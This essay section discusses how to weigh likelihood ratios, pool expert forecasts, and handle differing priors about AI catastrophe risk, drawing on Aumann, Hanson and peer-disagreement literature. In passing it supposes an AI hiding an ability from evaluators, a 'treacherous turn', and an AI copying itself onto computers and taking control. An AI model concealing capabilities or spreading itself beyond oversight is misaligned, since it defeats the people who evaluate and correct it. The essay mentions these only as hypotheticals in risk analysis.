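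*Aumann's Agreement Revisited* retells an example by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that shows how much the effect of evidence can depend on trust in its source. A man announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. Two viewers each start out 90% sure that the drug is safe, and both agree that he would certainly speak up if it weren't. The first viewer trusts him and puts the chance of a false alarm at 1%, so this viewer's confidence in the drug drops to about 8%. The second distrusts him and puts that chance at 99%, so the second viewer's confidence stays at about 90%. Their priors were identical, so dividing them out doesn't explain the disagreement.

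An AI company's warning about its own products raises a similar problem. A reader who thinks executives exaggerate danger to attract investors or regulation will assign the warning a likelihood ratio close to 1, while a reader who thinks they would rather keep quiet will assign it a large one. Nadia and Oskar's ratios of 0.33 and 0.98 for a quiet year also depended on their beliefs about whether dangerous AI gives early warnings, so a reader who used either ratio would be adopting the belief behind it.

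Dietrich's reason for accepting other people's likelihoods anyway is that nobody else may be able to judge their evidence. One juror, for example, may notice a suspicious smile that the others wouldn't recognise as suspicious. This is a good reason to trust an evaluator who has seen a company's redacted data, but a poor reason to trust somebody's reading of a public benchmark. For public evidence, the reader should ask for the two probabilities that make up the ratio and replace the one she doubts. Explanations also help. *Tell Me Why* (2025) compares the value of forecasters' reasons with that of their numbers alone, and overlapping sources are one of the main difficulties with using only the numbers.

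### Pooling several experts

Suppose three experts share a 1% prior. Each sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, so each reports about 4.8%. A reader's conclusion should depend on whether the experts saw the same evidence.

| What the experts saw | Combined likelihood ratio | Combined estimate | Average of their reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three saw the same finding | 5 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
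| One shared finding worth 2.5, plus one each worth 2 | 20 | 17% | 4.8% |
| Two saw the same finding, the third saw another | 25 | 20% | 4.8% |
| Three independent findings | 125 | 56% | 4.8% |

Averaging is right only in the first row. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (2020) cites the general result that, when people share a prior, a weighted average of their probabilities matches the Bayesian answer only in trivial cases. In the last row, the reports together justify more confidence than any one expert expressed. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call this "synergy" and argue that a good rule for learning from other people should allow it.

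Multiplying the three experts' odds as they stand would be even worse than averaging. It gives 5/99 cubed, or about 0.013%, because the calculation includes the low prior three times. The reader has to take out two of the three copies:

combined odds = product of the reported odds ÷ (prior odds)^(n − 1)

where n is the number of experts and their evidence is independent. Dietrich tabulates the results for two people. Here are his figures for a pair who both report 75%.

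| Prior they shared | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined estimate | 98.8% | 96.4% | 90% | 75% | 50% |

In the last column, both people saw evidence that lowered their estimates, so their combined estimate should be lower than either one. The same pair of reports can therefore justify anything from an even chance to near certainty. Surveys of AI researchers usually collect only final estimates, which aren't enough to tell which column applies.

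Some forecasters adjust the average of experts' estimates by making it more extreme. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows that the average should move away from the prior, by a lot if the experts' information is independent and not at all if it is fully correlated. People often push averages away from 50% instead, which causes errors for rare events. For example, this would lower the three experts' average of 4.8%, although each had seen evidence that raised their estimate from 1%.

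Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, calculated the worst-case extra squared error for a reader who sees two experts' final probabilities but knows neither their prior nor their evidence, compared with someone who knows everything. If the experts' evidence is independent, a rule that adds weighted log-odds keeps the extra error below 0.026. If their evidence may overlap in any way, no rule can guarantee less than 0.25, and she can achieve that by ignoring both experts and always answering 50%. The worst case for overlapping evidence is far-fetched, but it suggests that finding out what the experts have in common will help her more than a better formula.

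Dietrich handles partial overlap by having each subgroup with shared evidence meet and report what that evidence alone would lead it to believe. The group then divides out the duplicates. Ten experts could form 1,023 such subgroups, so this is practical only if just a few of them matter. Having the experts share their evidence first is usually easier. Most people who forecast AI risk have read the same essays and seen the same test results, so their estimates probably belong near the top of the first table, and a long list of worried or relaxed experts adds less evidence than it seems to.

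Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, find support for geometric averaging when experts have shared all their information and differ only in how they interpret it. For a yes-or-no question, this means averaging the log-odds. The participants in the eight-week study were roughly in this position. The ordinary average of their final medians is 10%, and the geometric average is 1.7%.

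The main argument for geometric averaging is that it gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. If everyone learns of a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10, the two medians become 1.2% and 71%. Their ordinary average is 36%, but averaging before updating gives 53%. The geometric method gives 15% in either order. That consistency is attractive, but it doesn't show that the original pooled estimate of 1.7% was reasonable. Geometric averaging also gives great influence to the most extreme forecasters, so a single answer of 0.0000001% can greatly lower a small group's estimate.

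### Trying a range of priors

A reader can also try several priors and see which conclusions hold under all of them. The table below uses invented numbers to show the chance of catastrophe by 2100 under two beliefs about intelligence and two about markets, before and after evaluators catch a leading company's AI hiding an ability. The likelihood ratio of that finding is 4 in every case.

| | Firms correct dangers in time | Firms correct dangers too late |
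|---|---|---|
| Abilities arrive separately | 0.5% → 2% | 3% → 11% |
| Abilities arrive together | 5% → 17% | 25% → 57% |

If a safety rule is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 1%, people in all four cells should support it after the finding, even if they still disagree about intelligence or markets. But the decision on a measure so expensive that it makes sense only above 20% depends on both beliefs.

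A reader who is unsure of both beliefs can weight the cells by their probability. If she gives a 60% chance to abilities arriving together and a 50% chance to firms being too late, and treats the two as independent, her estimate before the finding is 9.7%. More than three quarters of that comes from the bottom right cell. After the finding, her estimate should be 30%. Keeping the same weights would give only 25%, because the finding was more probable in the dangerous cells and she should now give them more weight.

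She should also vary the likelihoods. Someone who trusts firms might see the discovery partly as a sign that testing works, and use a likelihood ratio of 2 in the left-hand column. The results there would be 1% and 9.5%.

Testing a range of priors from almost zero to almost one will make every conclusion look fragile, so it is more useful to try priors that informed people really hold. Starting from the study's final medians, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 would raise the typical sceptic's estimate to 1%, and evidence about 25 times more probable in a safe world would lower the typical worried participant's estimate to the same level.

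### Weighting experts by their record

Another way to choose between priors is to trust people who have forecast well. The usual minimum standard is calibration, which *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) defines to mean that when a forecaster repeatedly reports a probability p, the event happens about that often. Human extinction can't happen repeatedly, so nobody can be calibrated about it in this sense.

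Even when experts are perfectly calibrated, their forecasts may not tell a reader what probability to adopt. In an example from that paper, one expert gives an event a daily probability of 1/3 for the first two thirds of a period and 2/3 for the rest. The other gives 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 after that. In the middle third they agree on 1/3, and a reader might naturally adopt that number. But because both experts are calibrated, the event happens on two thirds of days in the first and last thirds. Their forecasts of 1/3 can then match the overall frequencies only if the event never happens in the middle third. A reader could discover this only from a long joint record of the forecasts and outcomes.

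Track records also accumulate slowly for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent disasters a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 3% chance. Each disaster that does not happen favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.03, so it takes about 78 of them to reach a factor of ten. A single disaster would favour the second forecaster by a factor of 30. After an extinction, though, nobody would be left to update the scores, so the visible record will favour low estimates whether or not they are right.

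Researchers use forecasters' track records on nearer questions, such as how fast AI will improve, to decide how much weight to give their views on long-run risk. This helps only if skill on the nearer questions carries over to the long-run ones. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk, so giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would have hardly changed the group's estimate of that risk. A track record can still help with part of an estimate. Someone who has repeatedly predicted AI's progress correctly deserves extra weight on when powerful AI will arrive, but that record doesn't show that they can predict what the AI would do once it was in control.

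### Whether rational people can keep different priors

All these methods leave the reader with her own prior, and some theorists doubt that she is entitled to a prior of her own. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

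The proof starts from the smallest set of possible worlds that both people commonly know to include the real one. The first person's information could place her in any of several parts of this set. Her probability for the event must be the same in every part, or it wouldn't be common knowledge, so it is also her probability across the whole set. The same holds for the second person. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability across the whole set, so their two probabilities are equal.

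Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. If one gets a head and the other a tail, their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they compare numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If they may have tossed it more than once, 2/3 could come from one head or from three heads and a tail, so they can't agree at once. But they will eventually converge if they keep exchanging revised numbers.

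The participants in the eight-week study exchanged estimates repeatedly and remained far apart, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that the proof needs conditions the usual summary omits, such as common knowledge of which prior people share and that everybody updates on it correctly. Aumann noticed that people who respect one another often disagree, and thought this might count against the idea of a common prior. He also allowed that they might suspect one another of systematic bias. Both explanations fit the study, in which many sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and worried participants thought the sceptics relied too heavily on base rates.

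The economist John Harsanyi held that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, supports a similar conclusion by considering where priors come from. He imagines each person before anyone knows which prior they will get. Each person's beliefs at that stage about how genes, upbringing and culture determine people's priors form what Hanson calls a pre-prior. Under his rationality condition, a person's actual prior should match their pre-prior after updating on who received which prior.

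Two astronomers might have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Under Hanson's condition, neither can believe that nature might just as easily have swapped their priors. Each has to believe that his own prior would have been different if the universe had been different, and that the other's prior carries no further information once he knows his own. This is very hard to reconcile with genetics, since a gene for optimism is no more common in people whose circumstances justify optimism. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson describes the required attitude as believing that "my prior had special origins".

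This condition is a useful test of whether temperament should influence judgements of AI risk. Suppose Luis is calm about AI mainly because he was a calm child, and Petra is worried about it because she is anxious about most things. Neither has a good reason to think their temperament depends on the facts about AI, so on Hanson's account both should adjust their priors. The test doesn't apply to what they have learned, because Hanson treats differences in information separately from differences in priors.

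*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* finds the argument interesting but not clearly right. One difficulty is that a pre-prior must also come from somewhere, and two people could disagree about that too. Dietrich raises another problem, which is that some experiences, such as hearing a sound for the first time, involve something a person had no concept of before, so they can have no earlier probability to update. This objection seems strong for AI, because hardly anyone had a probability for a treacherous turn before somebody described one to them. Two people who form such a concept in different ways may end up with different priors without either having made a mistake.

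Philosophers discuss the same problem under the name "peer disagreement". A peer is someone about as well informed and as good at reasoning on the question as you are. On conciliatory views, you should move towards the opinion of a peer who disagrees, and in the best-known version, according to PhilPapers, you should split the difference. On steadfast views, you may keep your own opinion at least sometimes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a third group of views, on which the right response depends on whether either side was highly justified to begin with. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin notes that critics have attacked conciliation so often that someone has already written its obituary, and then defends it.

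"Splitting the difference" between 0.12% and 20% could mean about 10%, if we average the probabilities, or about 1.7%, if we average the log odds. The two sides also have to accept each other as peers, and the argument often stalls there. A worried researcher may not accept a forecaster who has never trained a model, and the forecaster may not accept a researcher with no forecasting record. Either could be right, but neither should treat the other's estimate as proof of incompetence, since that would let anyone dismiss every disagreement.

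The steadfast position is easier to defend under permissivism, the view that one body of evidence can rationally support more than one probability. One argument for the opposing view, uniqueness, is that people rely on strangers' opinions all the time, which would make little sense if rational people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) criticises this argument using a rule that in effect adds another person's evidence to your own. If you know enough about someone's prior to separate it from what they learned, you can benefit from their opinion without sharing that prior. Accepting permissivism therefore means giving up much less than it first appears.

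### Arguments from where a belief came from

People often skip these methods and dismiss a view because of its origin. They might say that safety researchers worry about AI because worried people become safety researchers. Such explanations are often true, but either side can use them against the other.

| Supposed origin | Used against worried people | Used against unworried people |
|---|---|---|
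| Self-selection | Those who fear AI choose to study its dangers | Those who don't fear it choose to build it |
| Social influence | Many know one another through effective altruism | Engineers and forecasters have their own circles and reputations |
| Professional training | Computer security teaches people to expect attacks | Economics teaches people to expect adjustment |
| Personal interest | Grants and status depend on the danger | Salaries and shares depend on AI's success |

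Self-selection makes agreement within a profession nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose 1,000 students hear the case for AI risk. If it is sound, 200 find it convincing and become safety researchers, and if it is unsound, 100 do. Either way, every safety researcher is worried, so their unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 1. The number who joined would be informative, but only to someone who knew what number to expect. The students who weren't convinced and went to work on making AI more capable are unanimously calm in both cases, so their agreement is equally uninformative.

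The sceptics' refusal to change their views after 80 hours of study is some evidence that the case for worry is weak, but the organisers had picked them because they already disagreed with it. The worried participants had heard the best arguments for calm and mostly weren't persuaded either.

Social influence is a reason to count fewer opinions. Each side in the study trusted its own kind of expert. If twenty people adopt the views of three people they respect, a reader has at most three independent opinions, whether the twenty do so out of trust or to fit in.

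Training is harder to assess, since it gives people knowledge as well as habits. It also doesn't always shift their views in an obvious direction. People trained in philosophy, for instance, learn to take long arguments seriously, but they also see how often an argument with plausible premises fails to convince anybody else.

The origin of a belief is a good reason to discount it when it shows that the person would hold the belief whether or not it was true. The best way to check is to ask what would change their estimate. Both groups in the study named findings that would change theirs, so neither group's estimate was simply a product of its background, although their backgrounds help to explain where they started.

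### Priors that deserve to stay

Discounting a prior can also throw away knowledge. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most physicists thought this extremely improbable because of decades of experiments on how atomic nuclei behave. Attempts to repeat the result failed. A reader who had treated the physicists' low prior as professional prejudice and divided it out would have taken the announcement far too seriously.

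Suppose a reader puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% because she knows little about the subject, while an AI specialist starts at 2% and moves to 4% after a worrying test result. The specialist's odds have roughly doubled. If the reader doubles hers, she ends at 18%, further from the specialist than before. Doubling her odds is right if the specialist's 2% was a hunch. But if it summarised years of relevant observation that the reader lacked, she should take that evidence into account before applying the test result.

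She can tell the two apart by asking the specialist to name the cases behind the prior, say whether anyone recorded the cases that turned out differently, and explain why the same causes should still operate. The sceptics' belief in slow adoption does fairly well on these questions. American factories, for example, took about forty years to switch from steam to electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Firms that adopt AI will face some of the same delays. But an AI that copies itself onto existing computers doesn't have to wait for anyone to redesign a factory, so the record is much weaker evidence about how fast it would spread.

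The belief that a more intelligent species displaces others also rests on real cases, but we can learn very little from them about whether engineers can choose a powerful AI's goals. A reader could reasonably keep an economist's prior on how fast firms adopt AI and a security specialist's prior on how often intruders go unnoticed. Nobody has a comparable set of cases for the goals of an AI more capable than its makers, so she should try the widest range of priors on that question.
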